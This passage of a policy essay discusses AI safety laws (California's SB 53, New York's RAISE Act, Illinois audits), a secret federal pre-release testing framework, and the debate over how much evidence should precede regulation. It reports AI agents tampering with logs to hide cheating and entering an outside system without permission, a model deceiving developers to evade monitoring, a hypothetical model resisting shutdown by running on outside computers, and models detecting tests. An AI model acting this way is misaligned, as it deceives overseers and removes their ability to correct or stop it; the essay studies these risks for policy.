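A safety framework is a company's own account of how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

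An audit could add an outside check on the company's account, which the other two laws don't provide. How much this helps depends on what the auditors examine. A company could follow its framework perfectly even if the framework sets its threshold for danger too high.

Anyone can read what the companies publish, but California's incident reports and internal-use assessments go to state officials in confidence. Beyond the published documents, legislators are sure to get only the anonymised yearly summary. Reading it will show them roughly how many incidents there were, but probably not enough to judge whether a witness has described one accurately. None of the laws routinely gives legislators the logs or test results that rival experts would need to settle what happened.

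SB 53 also leaves companies a lot of room to decide what counts as a critical safety incident. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a hard case for that definition. OpenAI's agents had interfered with logs to hide their cheating during a test of hacking skill rather than honesty. Nobody was hurt, so the duty to report would depend mainly on whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Presumably Kokotajlo would say it did and a sceptic would say it showed only careless security. The company makes the first judgement on that question. Requiring a report whenever an agent tampered with logs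 or entered an outside system without permission would avoid the need for that judgement, but it would produce many reports of minor incidents.

### The federal testing framework

The federal government may know more about unreleased models than any state does, but it has published very little. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for developers to give officials access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal site Lawfare. The White House said it had finished the framework by 1 August. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

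Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

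On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it was holding back, which came to 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority
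- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release

The Trump administration refused to release information on an AI testing framework, mainly on grounds of national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

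Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and a hostile government might want to know who had early access to a powerful model. Details of the tests could help a developer prepare a model to pass them. There seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing the legal basis for the framework or which kinds of risk officials test for.

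Despite the refusal, Congress may be able to see the seven pages. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and members can read classified documents in closed session. A committee chair could therefore ask for the pages and subpoena them if the White House refused. The administration might then claim executive privilege, particularly for the draft order, and the dispute could last for months.

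Even the full framework would only show a committee how officials test models. Members would also need the test results to check a company's testimony. Lawfare's analysis calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. If that is right, officials are already using evidence that no rival expert can challenge to decide which risks are acceptable.

### How much evidence should come first?

Disclosure laws take time to produce evidence, and legislators disagree about what to do in the meantime. In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers argued that AI policy should rest on evidence and that laws should help generate it. They count loss of control among the risks with only partial evidence, and treat experts' disagreement about it as a reason for governments to collect more evidence.

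Bommasani and his co-authors want legislators to encourage testing before a model is released, require more disclosure to the public, and monitor harms after release. Outside researchers often have to break a model's safeguards to measure how easily someone could misuse it, but companies' terms of service forbid this. Bommasani's group wants legal protection for researchers who do it in good faith, like the protection that exists in cybersecurity. Several of the group's members disclosed ties to AI companies, but these measures would mostly place new demands on companies.

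In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published earlier that year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agreed that evidence is indispensable but warned that too high a standard of proof leads legislators to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose much of what outsiders get to study. Harms that are easy to measure attract more research than diffuse ones, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data. They added that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used demands for better evidence to delay regulation.

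The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and his co-authors also want the first AI laws to make it easier to find and study risks, through measures such as incident reports and outside assessments. Bommasani's group cites the same history of tobacco and fossil fuels as a warning. Both could support SB 53. They differ mainly in emphasis. A legislator who wants to postpone a costly restriction will find it easier to quote Bommasani's group, even though that group writes that policymakers should not stay idle.

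The practical dispute is over restrictions such as a licence or a pause, and whether it would be worse to impose one needlessly or to fail to impose one that was needed. Ernest Pollard and Shields Warren disagreed about the same thing at the 1957 fallout hearings. Casper's argument is strongest when harm would be irreversible and evidence would come late. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and its legislature will receive the first yearly summary in 2027. Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of that year.

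But if missing evidence never counted against a restriction, legislators could justify almost any rule, including one that did nothing about the danger. Legislators who act early should be able to say what evidence would lead them to repeal the rule.

As a partial solution, Bommasani's group suggests agreeing on the response before the evidence arrives. Suppose a law required a developer to suspend a model if independent testers found that it could keep running on outside computers for a week while the developer tried to stop it. Suppose also that a suspension would cost $10 billion. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance of such a finding would expect the rule to cost $100 million on average. A worried expert who puts the chance at 50% would expect a cost of $5 billion, but would think it worth paying because a suspension would happen only if the danger were real. Both could therefore support the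 law despite their different forecasts.

Such a law needs testers with enough access to run the experiment, and a company that expects bad results has a reason to deny them that access. The law also works only if a warning comes in time. Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a dangerous model might pass the tests.
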